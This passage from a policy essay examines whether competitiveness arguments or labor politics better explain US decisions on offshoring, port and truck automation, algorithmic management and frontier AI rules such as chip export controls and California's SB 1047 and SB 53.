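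Some Democratic governors acted without waiting for a law. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Stung by Work Sent Overseas* (2004) describes offshored state contracts as a big issue in the races of Joe Kernan in Indiana and Mike Easley in North Carolina. Kernan had canceled a contract for the American arm of Tata, an Indian company, to upgrade the computers that processed Indiana's unemployment claims. Kernan lost in November, and Easley won.

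### What Congress did

The Senate voted twice by wide margins for restrictions on offshoring. In October 2003 it voted 95 to 1 to keep federal jobs from going abroad when agencies handed them to contractors. The rule became law in January 2004 but covered only job competitions that agencies ran with that year's money.

In March 2004 Senator Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much broader ban, which would also have covered other federal contracts and state work paid for with federal funds. Nextgov's *Senate limits federal offshoring* (2004) reports that changes by two Republican senators softened it, and it passed 70 to 26. According to Datamation's *Senate Blocks Anti-Offshoring Measures*, contractors could still send work to the 28 countries that had signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, and there were waivers for defense and homeland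 security. The ban would not take effect until the Commerce Department showed that it would not harm the economy. Datamation concludes that little was left to ban, but this is slightly overstated, because India, the destination that worried Americans most, had not signed the agreement.

House and Senate negotiators, led by the Republican congressman William Thomas, removed even this version from the final tax bill in October, according to Government Executive's *Congress drops measure limiting offshore outsourcing* (2004). An association of information technology companies praised the decision.

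The same bill let companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Supporters predicted as many as 500,000 new jobs, but the Senate defeated an amendment that would have required companies to use the money for job creation. In *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (2011), Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes found that companies mostly passed the money to shareholders and that the money did not raise their investment or employment at home.

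Foreign pressure did influence this law, through a tariff that moved legislators in a way that general warnings about competitiveness did not. The World Trade Organization had ruled that an American tax break for exporters was an illegal subsidy, and in March 2004 the European Union began to charge a penalty tariff on American goods, starting at 5 percent and rising by one point a month. Congress repealed the tax break that autumn.

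### Outsourcing taxes and call centers

The idea returned in 2025, and this time a Republican proposed the stiffest measure. In September Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced the HIRE Act, which would put a 25 percent tax on payments to foreign companies or workers for services that benefit American consumers. The bill would also stop companies from deducting the payments from their taxable income. A company that pays $100 for a foreign call center now saves $21 in federal corporate tax, so the service costs it $79. Under the bill it would pay $125, or 58 percent more.

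Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, had introduced a milder bill in July. Their Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before moving a call center abroad, and would cut off new federal grants and loans to companies that moved one. Callers could find out where an agent was and ask for one in the United States. Kerry had proposed in 2003 that agents disclose their location. The new bill also requires companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI, and so treats offshoring and AI as similar threats to the same jobs.

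Neither bill has become law. Trump did act against foreign workers inside the country by imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in September 2025. Technology companies use these visas to hire engineers from abroad, so he would have had good reason not to impose the fee if winning the AI race had always come first for him.

### Why trade drew more anger than machines

Diana Mutz, a political scientist, argues in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021) that Americans blame trade for job losses caused more by automation, and that this mistake affects which policies they support. Automation is the larger cause only if it includes, besides industrial robots, the many other technologies that let factories produce more with fewer people. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999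 to 2011. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots eliminated about 400,000 between 1990 and 2007.

Nicole Wu found a similar pattern in *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), using the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. Workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of these views. This is a correlation, and some of these workers may have faced foreign competition that her controls did not capture. Her later survey experiment, *"Restrict Foreigners, Not Robots"* (2023), tested how Americans respond to the threat of automation and found that their responses depended on their party.

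In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik gave Americans a story about workers losing their jobs and randomly varied the reason, for example new technology, bad management or a move abroad. Respondents chose between no government action, payments to the workers and limits on imports. The sample was 5,685 people recruited online, according to a summary of the study by Balduini, Burgoon and colleagues in *Secular Economic Challenges and Public Support for Policy Interventions*. Offshoring raised demand for import limits the most, especially when the jobs went to a developing country. Demand for import limits also rose when new technology had replaced the workers, although such limits would not bring those jobs back.

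People judge policies for dealing with job loss in almost the same way whether the threat is globalization or technology. Balduini and colleagues found this in two conjoint experiments with 20,000 people in eight rich democracies. Respondents chose between policy packages in which seven features varied at random, including the cost, who paid and whether the package offered income or training. *Globalisation and automation as sources of labour-market competition* (Burgoon, Buzzelli and colleagues, 2023) found one difference in 13 European countries. People who worried about either threat wanted generous unemployment insurance, but those who worried about globalization also preferred national to European control of it.

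In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues studied automation alone. They told about 7,500 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a company that automates, then asked them to rate their agreement with several policies from 1 to 5. Among those who heard only about the downsides, retraining averaged 4.04, admitting fewer unskilled immigrants 3.55, taxing companies that replace workers 3.51 and trade barriers 3.27. The company in the story had not hired immigrants or moved abroad. Every group heard about layoffs, so these averages may reflect opinions people already held. They do suggest that people would support restricting automation as readily as restricting immigration or trade if given the option.

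Politicians have found it harder to win votes on automation than on offshoring. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Sophie Borwein, Bart Bonikowski and colleagues compared candidates' appeals about the two threats and found that appeals about offshoring changed support for the candidates, while appeals about automation did not. One likely reason is that voters already know where each party stands on trade. Most of this research dates from before AI became a campaign issue, so automation may well change more votes today.

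### What workers received

Factory workers sometimes got protection that the programmers and call-center workers at the center of the 2004 dispute did not. In 2002, for example, Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel. He lifted them in December 2003 after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union threatened to retaliate.

Compensation came mainly through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to trade. It paid for training, extended income support after unemployment benefits ran out and helped with the cost of health insurance. In 2004 it generally excluded service workers, as Levine explains, so a laid-off programmer usually could not qualify. Congress admitted service workers in 2009 and later excluded them again more than once. The program's authority to accept new workers expired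 in July 2022.

Even factory workers rarely used Trade Adjustment Assistance. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that when Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker, government payments in the affected areas rose by about $58 per person. The program accounted for 23 cents of that, and disability insurance for about $8.

The most popular new idea in 2004 was wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference if their next job pays less. Congress had already added a small version for older workers to the program. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below its minimum age of 50. They found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the long run, and that the insurance paid for itself. Wage insurance has never become a general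 benefit.

### What transfers to AI

In 2004, competitiveness concerns would have led governments to leave companies free to move work abroad, while labor politics would have led them to restrict it, especially in an election year. Legislators voted for restrictions, often by huge margins, but most of the contract bans failed and private companies remained free to offshore. This is evidence against labor politics as a guide to final policy. It is much weaker evidence that competitiveness was the reason, because business lobbying and Republican opposition to regulation would have led to the same result, and Romney's stated reason was the cost to his state.

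The pattern of weak laws may well repeat with AI. Disclosure rules and small preferences in public contracts let legislators respond to frightened workers without costing employers much, and the call-center bill already applies that approach to AI. Compensation that depends on the cause of a layoff will probably work worse for AI than it did for trade. With trade, officials could check whether imports had risen or a plant had moved, but a company that adopts AI may hire fewer beginners, so nobody has a layoff to report.

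In October 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a new tax on data centers and aid for displaced workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). Data centers give angry voters a target at home, which offshoring rarely did.

Foreign competition plays a different role in the debate over AI than it did in the debate over offshoring. In 2004 it gave politicians a reason to restrict companies, and Kerry could attack executives for sending jobs to Asia. With AI, many of the systems that threaten American jobs come from American companies, and those companies cite competition with China as their main argument against restrictions. Workers who object can no longer count on hostility to foreigners to help their cause, and it may hurt them.

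## Automation in American ports, trucks and workplaces

Since 2023, American unions have fought for limits on automation at ports, in trucking and in the management of staff. Businesses often replied that the limits would help competitors, though not always foreign ones. Port users cited competition from Asia, driverless-truck developers in California cited Texas, and the developers' lobbyists in Washington cited China. Because unions and businesses usually wanted opposite outcomes, these disputes include some of the best cases for testing whether competitiveness arguments drive policy.

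### The ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. On October 1, 2024, its members began their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after three days, when the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and port employers, agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years. According to Fortune (2025), the truce depended on a deal about automation by January 15.

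The argument was mainly about semi-automated container-stacking cranes, which travel part of their route without human input. An operator watching a video feed lifts and places each container, and employers can assign one operator to several cranes. Talks broke down in November, and USMX complained that month that the union wanted to restrict technology some ports had used for nearly two decades (USMX, 2024).

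The employers' case was mostly about land and jobs. The main example in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) is a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After it installed modern cranes, its volume nearly doubled and its daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200. By these figures, each worker handled about as many containers as before, so the gain came from fitting more cargo onto the same land. USMX chose the example, and other terminals may have cut more labor.

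More than 150 business groups signed a letter on December 6 that linked port modernization to global competitiveness, according to GCCA, a trade association for refrigerated storage and transport. News reports cited a World Bank and S&P Global ranking in which East and Southeast Asian ports took 13 of the top 20 places and no American port made the top 50. The union disputed those reports (Schuler 2024, *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify*). The ranking measures how long ships spend in port, which also depends on schedules, working hours and how much cargo each ship unloads, so a low rank is weak evidence that a port needs automation.

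The competitiveness argument also applies poorly to ports. Slow American ports raise costs for importers and exporters, but they lose little business to Asian ports, because a container bound for Ohio has to be unloaded in North America. The cargo most likely to leave a slow port would go through Canada, Mexico or the West Coast.

On December 12 President-elect Trump met Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, and took the union's side. According to the text the ILA published, Trump wrote that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm" it caused. He also said he would rather "these foreign companies" spent the money on dockworkers than on machinery (Supply Chain Dive). USMX replied the same day that the contract was about giving American businesses "access to the global marketplace" (USMX, 2024).

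President Biden had made a similar appeal when the strike began. Biden (2024) described USMX as a group of foreign-owned carriers with record profits and urged it to make a fair offer. He also declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike. Both men treated the employers as foreign, much as Kerry in 2004 had attacked companies that sent jobs abroad.

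Trump had electoral reasons to help the ILA. S&P Global notes that blue-collar workers were a core part of his support and that the ILA, which endorsed Biden in 2020, had not endorsed Trump's opponent in 2024. It adds that a president willing to raise the cost of trade with tariffs had little reason to worry about inefficient ports.

The two sides reached a deal on January 8, 2025. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it in February, according to Fortune (2025). Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* gives the main terms:

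- Employers cannot introduce equipment that is "devoid of human interaction."
- The union must agree to other new technology, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides cannot.
- Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including the cranes they already have.

The ban on full automation was already in the old contract, so the job guarantee was the union's main gain on automation. In return, the ports got more freedom to modernize. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, which would guarantee 152 jobs once all are running. Labor Notes points out that this is still less work than traditional cranes would provide, and that in New Jersey the new jobs will be in maintenance.

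Daggett gave Trump "full credit" for the deal. Trump's statement probably helped, because the strike deadline fell five days before his inauguration. Employers who might have hoped for a court order to end a long strike now expected a president who had publicly sided with the strikers. But the union had already won its raise and forced automation onto the agenda before Trump said anything.

West Coast ports had the same foreign rivals, but their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, agreed to let employers automate. At the Long Beach Container Terminal, driverless vehicles and cranes replace human operators entirely. Both unions can shut down ports, so the power to strike doesn't by itself explain why only one kept full automation out.

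### Driverless trucks in California

In 2023 the California legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds for at least five years. The vote was 105 to 6, with nine members not voting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters, the largest union of transportation workers, sponsored the bill, and highway safety groups backed it, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. The head of the state labor federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California, according to Fortune (2023).

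Manufacturers said a California bill to require drivers in autonomous trucks would send the industry elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Require Drivers in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom's business development office made a similar argument in an August letter to the bill's author, saying it could harm the state's economic competitiveness and that California "cannot risk stifling innovation." FleetOwner's *Road to humanless trucking hits a California-sized political pothole* quotes the letter and interviews Daniel Goff of Kodiak Robotics, a Mountain View company that did most of its testing in Texas. Goff said this was partly because of the power of labor in California.

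Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 22. In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2023), he gave a narrower reason than his staff had, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the authority to regulate these trucks. He also ordered a consultation on how to protect jobs. He did not mention other states.

A year later the legislature sent him a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, and he vetoed that too. This time Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, pointed out that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had authorized testing of heavy self-driving vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. He called the choice between workers and innovation a "false binary" and complained that the bill's supporters had refused several rounds of amendments.

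The staff letter is the best evidence that competitiveness influenced the first veto, because officials wrote it before the decision and made the argument to a legislator who did not want to hear it. Newsom's second veto message openly compares California with other states. But the vetoes did not let driverless trucks onto the roads, because existing DMV rules still kept them off. The DMV's draft replacements proposed phased permits and a ban on carrying passengers or hazardous materials. Newsom protected the DMV's right to decide, and he had appointed its head, a former Silicon Valley businessman. A governor who simply disliked losing control to the legislature would also have vetoed the bills.

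The lopsided vote also makes the Teamsters look stronger than they are. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so since around 1980. Legislators who expect a veto can please a union with little risk that the bill will become law, just as members of Congress could in 2004. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar truck bill in 2025.

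### Self-driving bills in Congress

In Washington, competitiveness arguments focused on China. Supporters made the same argument for two House bills in 2026, but only one included much for drivers.

The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards for self-driving vehicles, allow cars without steering wheels, and override state laws on the subject. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it as a way to keep America's lead over China, though it conceded in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* that China is ahead on measures such as miles driven. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that America was not competing with Europe "to regulate" but was "competing with China to innovate," Finviz reported.

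Unions opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted no. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

The BUILD America 250 Act did far better, and the House Transportation Committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22. The five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, bridges and transit includes the first federal rules for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to prove that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the terms, but despite its title, only the committee had voted, not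 the full House.

Several of the bill's terms address union concerns. A human must be on board when a vehicle carries children or hazardous materials. Remote drivers must hold the right licenses, work in the United States and stay within the legal limits on driving hours. Labor gets seats on the committee that will recommend further rules. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says the bill's training programs appear designed to address the concerns that complicated earlier bills. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way* (2026) puts the programs' budget at $27.5 million in 2027, rising to $29.5 million by 2031. That is roughly $140 million over five years, or about 0.025 percent of the bill's total.

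Both sides welcomed the result. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association warned the committee in a letter that China was "moving aggressively to dominate this industry" (AVIA, 2026). The Teamsters (2026) praised the framework as something for state and local governments to "build upon," but Kodiak's chief executive told CCJ that it would replace the patchwork of state rules with a single federal standard. These readings conflict, and Peters and colleagues explain that existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws would also cover driverless trucks, which supports Kodiak's reading and could make a future version of AB 316 unenforceable.

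The China argument was the same for both bills, so it cannot explain why one passed by a single vote and the other almost unanimously. Concessions to labor probably explain part of the difference. Committee members also wanted money for roads in their districts, which may explain the rest.

Even so, the full House had not voted on the larger bill by November, and Democrats had won control of the chamber from January 2027. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) writes that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, wants to start the next round of negotiations from the same text. Davis objects because he thinks the bill continues a failed approach to transportation spending. Congressional leaders could have found time for a vote if China's progress had made the bill urgent.

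The Teamsters have also used the China argument. In May 2026 they endorsed the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban internet-connected vehicles made in China, including driverless trucks. Sean O'Brien, the union's president, said in the endorsement (Teamsters, 2026) that China wanted to "undercut American workers" and that foreign adversaries could use the technology for surveillance. One of the bill's two sponsors is Bernie Moreno, the Republican who proposed the tax on outsourcing.

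The United States can respond to Chinese competition by banning Chinese driverless vehicles or by deploying American ones faster, but the two policies affect drivers differently. A ban protects drivers' jobs from Chinese vehicles without exposing them to American ones. It also weakens the argument for deploying American vehicles quickly, because Chinese companies cannot take a market they are barred from. American companies would still have to worry about losing sales in other countries.

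### Algorithms as managers

Employers also use software to schedule, monitor, rate and sometimes fire their workers. In 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act," which unions supported. It would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems to make decisions about them, and to tell anyone they disciplined or fired if the decision was based mainly on such a system, according to HR Dive.

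Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements," which would have applied even to "the most innocuous tools," such as scheduling software. This objection to the bill's breadth did not depend on competition with any rival. Lobbying was heavy that year, though. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) describes an unprecedented increase in lobbying by technology companies against AI bills. It also reports that California's privacy agency greatly weakened its rules on automated decisions after the industry objected.

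On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed four narrower laws. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes them:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and makes a person check the decision when the system is the main basis for it |
| SB 951 | Makes employers include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI is a substantial cause |
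| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system |
| AB 1331 | Generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms |

California's union federation sponsored SB 947 and SB 951, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Governor Newsom signed them on the last day to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). He was widely expected to run for president, and may have been more willing to sign because a Democratic candidate needs union support.

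Newsom also presented these restrictions as a form of leadership. In Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), he mocks the White House and says that California "continues to lead." In 2023 his staff had used the state's leading position as an argument against a limit on automation.

### Taxing, reporting and preventing AI layoffs

Other states have proposed several responses to AI layoffs, but Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) found that few of the bills had become law. A New York proposal would tax businesses that automate jobs. Bills in New Jersey would financially reward businesses that hire workers displaced by automation.

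New York began asking about AI in its mass-layoff notices in 2025, but by October no employer had given it as a reason. By then, the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted about 17,000 job losses nationwide that year for which companies cited AI or automation. The two counts cover different areas, but they suggest that companies will talk about AI to investors and avoid naming it on a government form. SB 951 may have the same problem, since only the employer knows why it cut the jobs.

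Unions and their allies had more success with bans that covered a single occupation. Illinois prohibited replacing therapists and community college teachers with AI, and Oregon and California barred companies from advertising chatbots as licensed nurses. Long Beach, California, limited self-checkout in stores. Many of these jobs involve patients or students, so the laws also appealed to people who were not especially concerned with protecting jobs. Khan and Bernhardt found that civil society groups, not unions, sponsored many of the bills requiring human oversight. They also counted dozens of bills that year that would let companies deploy driverless vehicles.

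### Strikes, parties and the threat to leave

| Decision | Competitiveness explanation predicts | Labor explanation predicts | What happened | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports, 2024–2025 | Presidents press for automation | Presidents back the union | Both backed the union, and the contract allows partial automation with job guarantees | Well, for labor |
| California trucks, 2023 and 2024 | Veto | Sign | Two vetoes | Somewhat, for competitiveness with other states |
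| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Approve by a wide margin | Block or change | Approved 12 to 11 in a House panel | Somewhat, for labor |
| Federal truck rules, 2026 | Pass quickly | Pass only with terms for drivers | Approved 62 to 2 in committee with such terms, then stalled | Hardly |
| Workplace algorithms in California, 2025 and 2026 | Veto | Sign | One veto, then narrower laws | Hardly, since opponents argued mainly about cost |

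Unions' power to stop work explains much of the pattern. Dockworkers could close every major port from Maine to Texas, and they won job guarantees from their employers. The Teamsters could not pressure companies like Kodiak this way, because driverless trucks have no drivers to go on strike, so they had to rely on legislators and a governor. Even dockworkers did worse through legislation. According to Bloomberg Government, California's governor vetoed a bill to discourage automation of longshore jobs.

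The decision-maker's party explains less. Biden and Trump both backed the dockworkers, while Democratic governors in California and Colorado vetoed truck bills. AB 316 passed with votes from both parties, and a Republican sponsored the Teamsters' favored ban on Chinese vehicles. Trump sided with workers against port machinery in December 2024, but his administration later threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules might stifle innovation. One explanation for the difference is that he saw AI as a race with China and port machinery as a dispute with foreign shipping companies. Another is that American technology companies could fund independent political groups that supported him, while federal law bars foreign companies from spending money on American elections.

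Both presidents could also support the dockworkers without spending public money or signing a law, and the shipping lines and their customers would pay for the extra jobs. The port dispute is good evidence that fear of foreign competition did not move either president to favor automation, but it doesn't show whether they would have backed the union if that had required public money or a new law.

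The explanation that companies might leave California fits the truck vetoes best. A port cannot move, and most employers covered by SB 947 cannot leave the state over a rule about firing people. Truck developers could easily test elsewhere, and Newsom's staff, and Newsom in his second veto message, cited more permissive states as a reason not to tighten California's rules. This is the kind of regulatory competition that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found to be rare. Other explanations still matter, because employers were equally unable to leave when Newsom vetoed SB 7, and because Kodiak had already moved most of its testing before he vetoed AB 316.

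## American rules for frontier AI

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on what Sacks calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Frontier AI is a good test of this claim because China has remained the rival while presidents, bills and companies' demands have changed. The claim holds up fairly well for military spending and chips, but poorly for rules about AI models.

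### How the argument reached Washington

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that Altman's story was a sales pitch.

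In 2018, the Senate called Mark Zuckerberg to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government.

Defense contractors cared more about funding than about avoiding regulation. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was unprepared. It recommended quintupling Pentagon spending on AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for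 AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI also improved a great deal in those years, so the competitiveness argument may explain only part of the increase.

By 2025 companies were citing China to support almost everything they wanted from the government. OpenAI's comments on the White House's planned AI strategy mention China more than 30 times and in every proposal. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centers faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. OpenAI made this argument for every request, so the argument can't explain why the government granted some and refused others.

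Companies have also funded political groups that make this argument. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

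Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports work on AI risk and has close links to Anthropic. Readers can easily check the article's quotations and dates, but its judgment that the industry has overstated the race comes from one side of the dispute.

### The case that the rivalry is real

The companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but it has some factual basis. China's government did announce its goal, and Chinese developers have stayed close enough behind American ones to worry them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled OpenAI's best public reasoning model, even though American controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who often asks for regulation, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

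After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, several Biden officials came to assume that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first could gain an advantage nobody else could overcome. If all three assumptions are true, a delay of a few months could matter far more for AI models than it did for cranes or trucks. A port that modernizes late loses some efficiency but can still catch up.

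Critics reply that Chinese leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI. But China could use good models for its army and spies, so the rivalry can be real without a race to AGI. Biden's officials were not obviously cynical in citing China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior staff came back to China.

### Restricting chips and selling them

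Biden's officials acted on that belief in October 2022, when they cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American chipmakers lost sales, and organized labor had no obvious stake in the outcome. This is the American decision on AI that is hardest to explain without rivalry with China. Lobbying by think tanks and former staff of Schmidt's commission also played a part, but these lobbyists were not selling chips.

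Trump's advisers also want to beat China, and they have used that goal to defend selling chips. David Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and that America wins if the world uses its technology. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, made much the same argument and called export controls "misguided". Amodei continued to argue for tighter controls.

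The two camps disagree about what a chip sale does and when the race will end. If AGI is a few years away, computing power is the main constraint now, and each chip sold to China helps a rival at the worst time. If the contest is for customers and will last for decades, refusing to sell helps build a Chinese chip industry that will later compete with Nvidia. Knowing only that a president wants to beat China is therefore not enough to predict which policy to expect on chip sales.

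Trump's decisions changed faster than China's position did. His administration stopped Nvidia from selling China a weakened chip in April 2025, then allowed the sales again that summer. In December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The revenue condition fits neither theory well. If chips decide the race, the government should not sell them at any price, and if the aim is to keep Chinese customers, a 25 percent charge pushes them toward Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade negotiations with Beijing explain the timing better.

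Rivalry with China can still hurt American companies in Congress. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would bar American developers from advancing AI capabilities within China and ban trade in AI technology between the two countries, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In December 2026 members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect more hearings and subpoenas in 2027.

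### Two California bills

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued after a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

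Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he said California has a role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He did note that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, the country's first law aimed at the safety of frontier AI. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

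DeepSeek's release of R1 between the two decisions showed that China had come closer to the United States. If fear of losing to China had decided the veto, Newsom should have been more reluctant in 2025 than in 2024, but he signed the 2025 bill.

Between the two decisions, the bill changed much more than the rival did. SB 53 has no required tests, no mandatory audits and no special liability for disasters. It mostly requires developers to publish what the leading ones already wrote for themselves, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the other companies fought it far less than they had fought SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Lobbying and the design of the bill therefore explain the two decisions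 better than rivalry does.

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. This argument fit driverless trucks, but it is weaker here because SB 1047 would have applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based. A company could not have escaped it by moving to Texas, and few would have given up Californian customers to avoid a safety test.

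Labor politics also explains little. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported SB 1047, but advocates of AI safety led the campaign. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill on automated management that employers in general opposed. Two weeks earlier, he had signed SB 53, a safety bill that developers could accept.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so state laws matter more. Companies and the White House responded by seeking preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban for the Senate, tying it to federal broadband money. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race.

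On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. This is the clearest failure of the competitiveness argument in American AI policy, since Ted Cruz, a powerful committee chairman, had invoked China to support a provision that large technology companies wanted. The tally overstates the opposition. Cruz voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed, and others who favored a ban saw no point in voting for one that was going to fail. Republicans held 53 seats and no Democrat supported the ban, so a few defections were enough to defeat it. The House vote overstates the support, because members were voting on the whole tax bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterward that she had not known the ban was in it.

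Objections over states' rights probably did the most to defeat the ban. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers. Republican senators found it harder to ignore their own governors than Democrats' complaints about technology companies. Blackburn also worried about children's safety and about Tennessee's musicians, whom a 2024 state law protects from AI imitations of their voices. The Teamsters opposed the ban too, but the coalition was so broad that it could have won without unions. The industry was also divided. Amodei had publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt.

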